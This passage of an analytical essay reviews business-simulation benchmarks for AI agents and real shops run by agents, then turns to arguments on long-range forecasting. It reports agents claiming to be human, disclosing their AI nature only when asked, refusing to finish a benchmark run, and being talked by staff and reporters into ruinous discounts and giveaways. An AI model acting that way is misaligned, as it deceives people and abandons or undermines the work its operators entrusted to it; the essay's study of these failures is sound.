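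Researchers could test the effect of delayed evidence directly. A client might pay promptly for eight months and then default on everything, or a cheap hire might cause trouble only after a year. YC-Bench's code is public, and users can change its settings, including the deadlines and how fast trust grows. They could run the same models with the evidence arriving after a week, three months or nine months, keeping the work and the number of decisions the same. If scores fell as the delay grew, the size of the drop would measure how much of an agent's success depends on quick feedback.

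## CEO-Bench: a simulated software company run for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days. If the cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. The agent has to spend money for weeks before it can tell whether the spending was wise, whereas an agent that runs a simulated vending machine sees the results of most of its decisions within days. The three Princeton researchers published the benchmark in June 2026 and revised it in July.

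### What the agent can and can't see

The agent manages the company by writing Python code that calls 34 tools. It uses them to set prices, buy advertising, pay for product development and customer support, rent computing capacity and negotiate with large customers. It can also search a 19-table database of payments, subscriptions, support requests and other records.

Customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a private budget and a minimum quality that she will accept at each price. She subscribes if the product meets that minimum, and at each renewal she may switch plans or cancel. The simulation represents the product as a single number for quality, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge a model's ideas for changing a product.

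The agent never sees a customer's budget, minimum quality or satisfaction. It has to infer them from cancellations, support requests and posts on a simulated social network, where very unhappy customers post more often than mildly satisfied ones.

Costs usually appear at once and benefits later. Research projects take an uncertain number of days or weeks and improve the product by an uncertain amount. Satisfaction is a running average, so a bad outage still lowers it after the service recovers. The damage may show in the accounts only when customers come up for renewal. Unhappy customers also harm the company's reputation, which slows new sign-ups, including in related customer groups. A fall in sign-ups could come from an outage a month ago, a weaker economy or a competitor's new product.

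Meanwhile, customers' budgets and expectations drift at a different rate in each group, and the economy moves through cycles that the agent learns about late. Competitors periodically raise the quality that customers expect, and they also copy the agent's work. A competitor's launch can match 20% to 50% of the general improvements the agent has built up, so a ten-point improvement might leave an advantage of only five to eight points. Competitors are slower to copy improvements made for one customer group.

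CEO-Bench contains, in mild form, everything that separates a multi-year plan from a long software task. The delays last weeks instead of years, the competitors follow a formula, and Chen and colleagues left out fundraising, security and legal compliance to keep the runs affordable.

### Re-planning every week from a memory file

The agent can take any number of turns in each simulated week. In a typical week, it might start by searching the database and checking the social network. It then changes its prices or spending, submits a forecast of its cash four weeks ahead, and updates its notes. When it calls the tool that ends the week, the simulator runs the next seven days.

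At the start of each week, the harness clears the record of everything the agent did, leaving only the standing instructions and the agent's memory file. This happens about 71 times in a full run. Chen and colleagues chose this method because two publicly available harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, did not manage the context reliably enough over 500 days.

If an agent raises its prices in week 10, some customers won't reach their next renewal until week 14, and by then the harness has cleared the context four times. The database includes a history of the company's settings, so the agent can look up when the price rose. But it has to use the memory file to record why it raised the price, what it expected to happen, and what it planned to do if cancellations increased. In YC-Bench, by contrast, a failed job usually ended while the decision to accept it was still in the agent's context.

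In the June runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept trying new strategies as conditions changed. They added customers, altered plans and moved money between support and development. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly reacted to setbacks by cutting spending. Its company survived all three runs but never recovered its starting capital, and the best run ended with about $390,000.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own simulation on day 77, when it had $1.27 million. It grouped customers by the week they joined, estimated how many would renew, and projected the company's cash under scenarios from disastrous to optimistic. The 26-week projections ranged from a shortfall of about $8 million to a balance of about $30 million. On day 133 of its best run, GPT-5.5 reviewed its past negotiations to find out what large customers would pay. In one group, it had lost 403 of 413 deals after offering the middle plan at about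 $40 on average. The agents had to find these patterns themselves because the instructions didn't reveal the customers' limits.

### How the scores changed between June and July

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and ranked it by its best run. In the July version, Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $12.63 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run ended with $11.31 million, but its other two went bankrupt. Claude Opus 4.8's best run ended with $2.40 million. A rule-based baseline, a fixed program that uses no language model, ended with $15.76 million, more than any of these three models.

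The agents had looked much stronger a month earlier. In the June results, covered in The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*, three models finished ahead of the baseline, with GPT-5.5 third at $21.3 million. Fable 5's June score came with a warning that one of its runs stopped when the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in the other two.

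| | Best run, June | Best run, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.78 million | $2.40 million |
| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

A change in the simulator's rules on usage quotas may account for part of the drop. Each subscription includes a limited amount of use, and every use costs the company money for computing. One published formula subtracted a penalty from the quality a customer perceived if her quota was too small for her needs. Another, published alongside the July results, scales down all of the perceived quality instead. With the subtraction, an agent could perhaps have sold plans with tiny quotas, saved most of the computing cost and kept many of its customers. The baseline's quotas are fixed in advance, and its score didn't change. Whatever the cause, the leading scores fell by between two-thirds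 and nine-tenths after a revision, so the benchmark isn't yet stable and small gaps between models on it mean little.

Ranking by the best run favors models that take big risks. An agent with a one-in-three chance of making a profit in any run has a 70% chance of at least one profitable run in three. If a bankrupt run counts as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol's average was about $3.8 million, a third of its published score. A real company gets only one run, so the average and the bankruptcy rate would be more useful to its owner than the maximum.

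The three runs also used the same seed, so they show how much a model's own choices vary, but not whether a strategy that worked in this market would work in another.

The July version came out before GPT-6 Astra, the leader on Vending-Bench 2, so newer models may be able to beat the baseline. But a good score on one of these benchmarks is a poor predictor of a good score on the other. Fable 5 ended Vending-Bench 2 with about $5,700, roughly half of what Opus 4.7 earned, but on CEO-Bench in June, Fable 5 came first and Opus 4.7 lost most of its capital.

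The difference between the two tests may explain this. A vending machine makes money steadily once the agent has found good suppliers. In its best July run at NovaMind, Fable 5 had only about $626,000 left by day 30 because it was paying for development, advertising and capacity, and the profits came much later. An agent that treated the falling balance as a sign of failure would have stopped too early, and Opus 4.7 seems to have done roughly that. This fits the idea that skill with quick feedback and skill with slow feedback are partly separate, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

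### What went with success

Chen and colleagues compared the strongest models of June, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the rest on four skills.

Agents had to find out where to advertise. Each of the five advertising channels works better for some customer groups than for others. An agent that picked channels at random would put 20% of its money into the best one for each group. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did better than the other models, most of which fell below 20%. The models below 20% would have done better by spreading their money evenly, which suggests that they followed a wrong hunch without checking it against the sales records.

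The stronger models also forecast their own cash more accurately, and Opus 4.8 had the smallest error. The comparison covers only forecasts from the first four weeks, when most companies were still in business. Knowing how its spending will affect its balance a month later probably helps an agent. But the error also depends partly on the agent's plan, since an agent that does little has an easier balance to predict. Barak and Edelman's argument is also about events much further away than four weeks.

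The other two measures track particular words. Chen and colleagues measured how soon after a competitor's first improvement the word "competitor" appeared in an agent's files, and it appeared sooner for the leading models. They also found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 used the word "if" more often, which they took as a sign of planning for several possible futures. The agents' notes support this reading, because they include rules for what to do if a particular event occurred. But an agent that writes more will use every word more often, and writing down a condition doesn't mean acting on it, since agents in YC-Bench broke rules that they could see on every turn.

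The models also differed in how much of their development money they spent on improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors copy more slowly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 spent almost 90% of it this way, Kimi K2.6 spent 10%, and the other models averaged 43%.

All these comparisons are between two good models and a weaker group, so they can't separate the effect of one skill from another or from general ability. They also cover only the June runs. In those runs, Opus 4.8 led on forecasting and earned $27.78 million, but its best result after the revision was less than a tenth of that. If it forecast equally well in July, good forecasting was not enough to keep its earnings high.

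### A baseline with hindsight

The baseline is a simple program. It sets its prices, quotas and plan types on the first day and never changes them. It sells to a single customer group, spending $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. Including small amounts for general development and support, it spends about $7,050 a day, or more than a fifth of the starting capital every month. The program adjusts its computing capacity to match demand, and it would stop most of its spending if its cash fell to $100,000. A version with that limit at $300,000 earned exactly the same amount, so the cash apparently never fell to $300,000.

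Chen and colleagues found this program by trying 24 combinations of two price lists, two rules for choosing customers, three spending levels and two cash limits. They ran each one for the full 500 days and kept the best. They used the same seed for this search as for the agents' runs, so they had in effect tuned the program to the same market the agents faced, while the agents had no practice runs.

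The program also had information that the agents lacked. It looks up the best advertising channel for its chosen customer group in the simulator's own table, then places all its advertising in that channel. The agents can't see the table, and working out what it contains is one of the skills the benchmark measures. The people who wrote the program also knew how the simulator worked, which may have helped them decide which customer groups and spending levels to try.

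The result shows that a good fixed plan existed and that the agents had the tools to carry it out, but none of them found it and kept to it in a single attempt. It doesn't show that a simple rule plans better than the best AI systems. A person playing for the first time would make a fairer comparison, as would an agent that had 24 practice runs on other seeds. At June prices, a full run of the strongest models cost about $200, so the practice would cost roughly $4,800 per model. Testing the baseline on a hundred new seeds would need no language model and would show how much of the $15.76 million came from fitting one particular market.

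Chen and colleagues designed CEO-Bench to reward agents that keep revising their plans as the market changes, but in July the baseline, a program that revised almost nothing, beat every agent. Re-planning may be worth less in this simulation than its designers hoped, the agents may re-plan badly enough to lose money by it, or both. An agent that tries a new strategy each month pays for every trial and may drop a sound plan just before it becomes profitable.

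The benchmark seems to leave room for scores far above the baseline. Chen and colleagues estimate that the company could end with about $2.2 billion. The figure assumes that the company wins and keeps customers in all 26 groups and that it starts ten research projects, costing $9.2 million in total, on the first day, when it has $1 million. The researchers then multiply the result by 0.49 to allow for friction. They describe it as a loose estimate of headroom and don't claim that any strategy could reach it. The best possible score could be far lower and still be many times the baseline's.

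### Weaker competitors, other harnesses and a 50-day run

Chen and colleagues changed one part of the task at a time to find out what makes it hard. The task became significantly easier when competitors copied less of the agent's work, and much easier without competitors. Chen and colleagues conclude that the changing environment is a crucial part of the difficulty. But a strong competitor makes the task harder in two ways, because the agent has to notice the change and also pay more to keep its customers. The baseline never detects competitors. It copes by spending heavily on one customer group from the start, with about 97% of its development money going into the kind of improvement that competitors copy slowly. Much of the difficulty that competitors add may therefore come from the need for money and early commitment, and less from the need to adapt.

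The harness also affected the results. In June the researchers ran Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, instead of in their own simple harness. Both models took far fewer actions and earned less. The same thing happened in July with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the two products' built-in instructions, which were written for software engineering. A programming agent should stop when the tests pass, but an agent running a company has no comparable sign that it has done enough. A harness built for running companies might do better than any of those tried.

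The last experiment shortened the run from 500 days to 50, and the agents knew it. This should have helped if long-term planning were their main weakness. In June, only GPT-5.5 made a profit. In July, no model that Chen and colleagues evaluated ended with more cash than it started with. They conclude that today's models are weak at coordinating many decisions, even when the goal is near.

That may be right, in which case the low scores over 500 days would be little evidence about long-term planning in particular. But 50 days may be too short to earn the money back. Customers pay by the month, so most would pay only once or twice before the end. The baseline's spending plan uses about $340,000 in the first 50 days, before computing costs, and Fable 5 had spent over a third of its capital by day 30 of the run in which it later made $12.63 million. The best plan for a 50-day run might be to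 spend almost nothing, so the run would test whether an agent recognises that an investment can't pay off in time. GPT-5.5's profit in June, under the earlier rules, suggests that some profit was possible then.

Running the baseline for 50 days would help separate these explanations. If the baseline also lost money, the short run would be nearly unwinnable for anyone who invested normally. If it made a profit, the agents' failure would look like a general weakness in running the company. Testing several lengths, such as 50, 100, 250 and 500 days, would show more than testing only the shortest or longest, because an agent that planned badly over long periods should fall further behind a good fixed strategy in longer runs.

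### Business Arena

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from a team at Alibaba, avoids some of these problems. Each agent starts with $80,000 and runs a shop that buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses in other countries. The products, prices and delivery times come from real listings on Alibaba.com. Demand shifts, competitors change their prices, tariffs rise without much warning, and the agent has to get approval before it sells in a new market.

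Pan and colleagues ran 15 models ten times each and ranked them by their average result. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with $188,488, and MiniMax M2.5 came last with $20,856. Of all the runs, 51% lost money, and only four models kept their starting capital in every run. Rankings from any five of the ten runs mostly agreed with those from the other five, so these averages are steadier than a best of three. But all the runs used the same simulated market, so the results could depend on its details.

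The strongest strategy written by human experts ended with $436,195, more than twice the best model's average. Unlike the CEO-Bench baseline, it used only information that the agents could see. It estimated demand and profit for each product and destination, updated those estimates from its own sales, and used them to set prices, advertising and new orders. Some hindsight remains, because it was the best of a library of strategies and the experts who wrote it knew the simulator. Even so, it is better evidence than the CEO-Bench baseline that the agents missed opportunities they could have found.

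In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent re-planned successfully. By day 19 the shop had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock, some of it hardly selling. The agent stopped the program it had been using to run the shop, sold off the slow goods, paused its advertising, and rewrote its pricing so that buyers paid for freight and tariffs. The shop then kept trading. The empty account had made the mistake impossible to overlook.

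Many of the other losses had little to do with long-term planning. MiniMax M2.5 paid an average of $51,750 in fines for selling without the right approvals, nearly nine-tenths of its losses. In one run it charged the same price for a product in every country, although it had recognised that delivery costs differed, and it lost money on 98 of its 142 orders.

Pan and colleagues also ran fixed strategies that each got one thing right or wrong, to measure how much each kind of good decision was worth. Choosing products by evidence of demand earned $63,600 more than buying only the cheapest goods. Setting prices to cover all costs earned $50,300 more than charging extreme markups. Checking rumors about market events before investing earned only $6,600 more than believing every rumor, though ignoring events altogether did much worse. In this market, a high score is therefore mainly evidence of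 sound product and pricing decisions, rather than foresight about events.

Business Arena can also save the complete state of a shop, including the agent's context and files, and restart it from that point with a different decision. Researchers could return to the third week of a failed run, change one large order, and let the same agent finish the run. Repeating this with orders from later weeks would show how quickly mistakes become too expensive to repair.

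## Project Vend and Andon Market: real shops run by AI agents

Andon Labs, the start-up behind Vending-Bench 2, has also put agents in charge of real businesses, first vending machines in offices and later a shop and a café. Researchers can return a simulated shop in Business Arena to its third week and try a different stock order, but they can't rewind a real one, where the manager also has to wait for deliveries, customers and the next rent bill. Although these trials are small and loosely controlled, agents have worked in them through months of calendar time, which a simulation skips.

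### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office and let an agent called Claudius run it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes two phases. In the first, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

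Agents in other offices made similar mistakes. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines, tried six models and taken more than $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concludes that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although the company's staff regularly intervened. One agent held a happy hour in which everything, including special orders, cost a dollar. It sold a customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own count, it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 in revenue. It sought guidance from Andon Labs and canceled orders only after someone asked whether the offer was financially sound. The agent could have avoided these mistakes without long-term planning by comparing prices with costs.

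Claudius did much better in the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because nearly everything else about the trial also changed gradually, with no clean break between the phases. Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and rewrote the instructions. Claudius now had a web browser for comparing suppliers, a customer database, a record of what it had paid for each item, and a way to collect payment before ordering. A second agent took over T-shirts and other merchandise. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit. Anthropic's staff were also getting tired of pressing for discounts.

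According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a rule requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Prices and promised waits increased, but both became more realistic. A third agent, which Anthropic added as chief executive to set targets, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. The chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots, a problem that Sumner may also have had when copies of one model reviewed each other's code.

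Finding the cause of the improvement would require running the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools, in similar offices during the same months. Anthropic did give both setups to Wall Street Journal reporters, but to test how easily they could trick the agent, and the reporters got it to give away its entire stock.

Even steady profits would be modest evidence that an agent can plan over the long term, since running a vending machine seldom requires planning beyond the next few deliveries.

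### Andon Market from April to September 2026

Andon Labs' co-founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, began a larger trial in 2026. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says they signed a three-year lease on a Union Street shop at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, and told an agent called Luna to turn a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which went bankrupt in two of its three runs on YC-Bench, so the trial did not test the strongest system available. One of the founders says in SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) that they are not trying to prove that AI systems should run shops, only "to find out if they can".

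Luna found contractors and painters, designed a logo, chose the stock, set the prices, and interviewed and hired the staff. The founders signed the lease, and Petersson told Business Insider that they also helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

The rent comes to $270,000 over three years, so $100,000 covers about thirteen months of it, before any spending on wages and stock. Luna therefore had roughly a year to find something that sold, unless the founders put in more money. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes the local news site SFGate at length, cover events up to September.

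| Date in 2026 | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | The shop opened. Luna had forgotten to schedule anyone and got an employee to come in at the last minute | SFist |
| Late April | The shop had lost about $13,000, had far too many candles, and had closed for three days because of scheduling mistakes | The Star |
| Mid-August | Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts | Stan |
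| Mid-September | SFGate's reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, and $60,000 of the budget left | Slashdot |

Pirate Wires (2026) dates the opening to 1 April, perhaps counting from when staff started work.

Luna's early break-even estimate was better than its profit forecast. Luna calculated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even, Bloomberg reported in April. Rent is $250 a day, and one worker for eight hours at $22 to $24 an hour adds about $180, so the estimate is reasonable if the $500 is what remains after paying for the goods. But Luna also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Four months after opening, the shop still hadn't made a profit.

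The size of the loss is uncertain. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports a $62,000 loss after four months, whereas SFGate's figure a month later implies a loss of $40,000. The Hustle may have misread "down to $62,000" as a loss, or the two figures may count different costs. Rent and a single worker on duty come to about $13,000 a month, or $52,000 over four months, which fits the larger loss. A loss of $40,000 over five months is barely more than the rent. If that figure included every cost, sales would have had to cover wages, stock and fitting out the shop, and no visitor describes sales that high. More likely, Andon Labs pays some of the bills from another account.

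### The dismissal and the September visit

Luna wrote an attendance policy when it set up the shop but later lost track of the policy. One worker kept arriving late, which sometimes left the shop closed for hours. For months, Luna only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Eventually Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and then consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, and one of them told the worker.

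The lost handbook explains only part of the delay. Luna had issued the warnings about lateness itself, and even a manager with no written policy would probably have seen a problem well before the seventeenth late shift. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, adds that the same worker had bought snacks on the company card after Luna withdrew permission. Luna was then too quick to recommend a replacement, who had missed the first interview and might not have been qualified.

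Leniency may be a better explanation than forgetting. The Hustle reports that Luna answered late arrivals with "no worries", granted days off even when the shop had to close, and offered to lend an employee money. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's troubles arose because the model was trained to be helpful and so made business decisions as a kind friend would. If leniency was the cause, a model trained differently might have acted sooner with the same memory. Petersson sees developers already training newer models to be more ruthless in pursuit of a goal, which worries him.

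In September, the shop's shelves held board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers. An SFGate reporter who wanted a soda wasn't allowed to pay the clerk. He had to order by telephone from Luna, which at first misheard the request as one for a lollipop. The clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop and an AI had a checklist. Luna had mistaken a built-in electrical cover on the floor for a coaster and repeatedly asked him to remove it. He also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

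SFGate's reporter concluded that the experiment wasn't set up to give proper results, and he has a point. The founders left out price tags so customers would have to talk to Luna, which makes buying slower. The clerk told Axios in April that the staff weren't pushing sales and were seeing what went right and wrong. An experienced shopkeeper would also have struggled under those conditions, though she might have asked the founders to change them.

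### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month as the shop, on 18 April according to Business Today (2026). Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, manages the café, and baristas make the coffee. Mona handled the paperwork well, arranging electricity and internet contracts, obtaining permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertising for staff, and opening accounts with wholesalers.

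Mona's ordering was much worse. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), an Associated Press report from May, lists 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. Willison (2026) also reports 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes that Mona meant for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. In its first weeks the café took in about $5,700, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time costs, so the balance is weak evidence of how the café will do later.

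Mona's bread orders are more revealing because the feedback delay is only one day, about as short as it gets in a real business. On some days Mona ordered far too much, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon Labs, blames the limited context window, because Mona forgets its past orders once they drop out of it. Without a record of them, Mona can make little use of the quick feedback.

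Mona and Luna use models from different companies, yet both bought large quantities of things they didn't need. The cause could be a weakness that current models share, or something in the software around them, since Andon Labs built both systems. Comparing the café and the shop can't show which, because they also differ in country, budget and products.

### Execution, memory and strategy

Some of the failures were single steps done badly. Luna scheduled nobody for opening day, had mugs and shirts printed with a smiley face that came out as a plain circle, and told some applicants they were talking to an AI only when they asked. People usually notice mistakes like these within days, and a better model or a checklist may well prevent them, as Anthropic's rule about checking prices did for Claudius.

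In other cases the agent had the information but didn't use it when it was needed. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the employee bathroom and later listed them for sale. Mona's repeated orders are another example, as is the attendance policy, which was still in Luna's files when Andon Labs told it to look. The policy is the most worrying case for a plan that lasts years, because a manager needs documents like a shop's first handbook again much later. Luna had written the handbook down, but nothing prompted it to search its files.

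Strategy is harder to judge, because each step can make sense even when the business as a whole doesn't. Andon Labs wrote in 2025 that its agents handled smaller tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and general judgement. Backlund has similarly said that Luna does the individual tasks but perhaps lacks a strategic element. Luna's stocking decisions support his view. It knew roughly what the shop had to earn, yet it filled the shelves with candles, mushroom books and $28 mugs, and The Hustle reports that it often reordered products that didn't sell.

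Backlund's description overstates how well Luna did individual tasks, since it got many of them wrong. Backlund may also be too quick to blame strategy. Luna could have repeated its candle orders because it had forgotten the earlier ones, never compared orders with sales, or expected candles to sell. One could test this by showing Luna its stock and sales figures before every order. If it still kept ordering candles, the problem would be its judgement about what to sell. Project Vend gives some reason to expect the figures to help, because Anthropic got good results from showing Claudius what it had paid for each item and poor ones from adding an agent to set goals.

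It's also unclear how much of the strategy is Luna's. The agent told Sherwood News that it makes the strategic decisions and that a board of advisers at Andon Labs helps with certain things. In *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Labs post under Luna's name, the agent says it runs the business day to day but turns to the board for physical tasks. An agent's description of its own role is weak evidence, and a log of every time someone at Andon Labs stepped in would be more informative than the bank balance.

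### What only calendar time can show

Real shops expose AI agents to reactions that a simulation's designers would have to think of in advance. One of Luna's employees learned over several months that arriving late had no consequences. Another told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". Anthropic's staff also changed their behavior. When begging for discounts became boring, one of them proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

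Agents running real shops also have to wait for people. In 2025 the agent acting as chief executive of one vending business needed Andon Labs' staff to pay some refunds by hand, and they were slow to answer. After about half an hour the agent had recorded the payment system as permanently blocked and the business as destroyed, and it had written many useless notes and tasks about the crisis. The medical charity's director might wait eight months for a building permit. An agent in her place would have to leave the matter alone for most of that time, without concluding that silence meant refusal or writing so many worried notes that the useful ones became hard to find.

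A single shop can show that such things happen, but not how often they happen or whether a person would have done better. There is no comparison shop on Union Street with the same budget and telephone but a human manager, so nobody can separate the effects of Luna's mistakes from those of a high rent, an awkward way of paying, or the ordinary difficulty of opening a gift shop. Publicity makes the results even harder to interpret, because some customers came only to see the AI.

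Eight months is less than a quarter of the lease, and SFGate visited after five. Those five months didn't include Christmas, when a gift shop might expect its best sales. If the budget keeps shrinking by $8,000 a month, it will run out around the shop's first anniversary, with two years of rent still to pay. Closing then would show that this agent, in these conditions, couldn't keep a shop open for a year. It wouldn't show how an agent handles the third year of a plan, because no agent would have got that far. If Andon Labs adds money instead, the trial continues, but Luna no longer faces the risk of running out of money, which makes a real owner careful.

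According to KTVU, the founders plan to give Luna newer models during the lease. Keeping Sonnet 4.6 until 2029 would test a system that had been out of date for years, but replacing it means that no single model will have carried out the plan. Replacing it would, however, let Andon Labs test whether a new model can take over from its predecessor's notes, which matters for any long plan. For a fair test, Andon Labs would have to change the model and nothing else for several months, which Anthropic didn't do with Claudius. It could also ask Luna for dated forecasts of sales, cash and staffing at every stage, and score each one when its date arrives. For example, it took only three months to find that Luna's prediction of a profit within that time was wrong.

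## Barak and Edelman's argument about predicting distant events

A stronger model might have forecast the shop's first three months better than Luna did, but it is much less clear that any model could forecast how the shop will be doing in 2029. Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that extra intelligence hardly improves forecasts beyond a certain distance into the future. They concluded that AI systems will have a much smaller advantage in running companies than in engineering.

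Both accept for the sake of argument that someone may build an AI system that plans over years, but they doubt that it would outdo people by much. They think their claims are more likely true than false and don't present them as proven. The argument can be put in five steps:

1. The further away an event is, the larger the error in predicting it, until the error matches that of a simple baseline, such as assuming that things will stay at their long-run average.
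2. Past that distance, extra intelligence gains little, because even the best forecaster does no better than the baseline.
3. Leaders of companies and countries depend on judgements about distant events, while engineers produce work that others can judge as soon as they see it.
4. An AI chief executive would therefore have a smaller edge over a human one than an AI engineer would have over a human engineer.
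5. A human chief executive can use AI engineers and advisers, which narrows the AI chief executive's edge still further.

Barak and Edelman separate short-term from long-term work by when someone can evaluate it, so their distinction concerns feedback delay more than hours of labour. A bridge has to stand for a century, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Nobody can assess a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. (Barak and Edelman also argue that late rewards make such systems hard to train, which is a separate claim.)

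Barak and Edelman compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one made up entirely of AI systems. An AI adviser can justify a suggestion by its effect on something the human can measure. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, for example. The AI chief executive's advantage would have to come from strategies that can't be justified this way. A chess program may give up its queen because of a tree of moves and countermoves too large for a person to check, so its owner can only trust it. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies pay off outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would accept one.

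### The weather and the Swedish army

Their main analogy is weather forecasting. A large computer model is very useful for predicting tomorrow's temperature, but for a date a month away it does no better than the average for that time of year, which anyone can look up. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (September 2026) puts the limit at about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic.

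Chaos here means that small errors grow quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days. Measuring ten times more precisely then keeps the forecast useful for a little over three more doublings, or just under a week. More precision always helps, but each further gain of that size requires another tenfold improvement.

How far this applies to business or politics depends on how fast errors grow there. Errors grow slowly in some systems, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. An unpredictable system can also have predictable averages. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a particular day three years from now, but the winter will almost certainly be colder than the summer. The director of the medical charity mostly needs averages, such as how many people over seventy the town will have when her clinic opens,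 which she can estimate because most of those people already live there.

Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from Swedish army entrance tests, which the economist Dal Bó and his colleagues matched to men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
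| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Chief executives and politicians, most of whom earn more than doctors and lawyers, score lower than them on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman say that if leading a company or a country depended mainly on the ability to process information, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

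The Swedish figures could not have shown this even if it were true. The army graded recruits from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so the highest possible score is only two standard deviations above average. Some of the figures also point the other way. Chief executives' scores rise with the size of their company, and those who run the largest firms, whose decisions presumably reach furthest, score almost as high as lawyers and judges.

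The way chief executives and politicians are chosen is also poor evidence of what intelligence could do in those jobs. Medical schools choose students largely by grades, whereas boards and voters look for experience, contacts, ambition and trustworthiness. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped. But they say that people rarely agree on how well a chief executive has done, and a board that can't tell who did well will have trouble learning which qualities matter. The scores also cover a fairly narrow human range. An AI system might do things that no chief executive does, such as read every customer complaint on the day it arrives.

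The distinction between engineers and leaders is also unclear. A commenter on the essay pointed out that science depends on programmes lasting decades, and that a good software engineer plans far ahead when designing a large program. The commenter also thought that many companies care mostly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

### Human forecasts up to 25 years ahead

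Very few people have measured how prediction error grows over years. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that a well-designed experiment on forecasts of ten years or more takes at least ten years. Most arguments on either side rely on a few famous predictions that turned out right or wrong.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some suitable forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score them. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report that forecasters judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 cases in which a border might move or a region might break away. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Some specialised in the topic,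 and the others were well-educated generalists.

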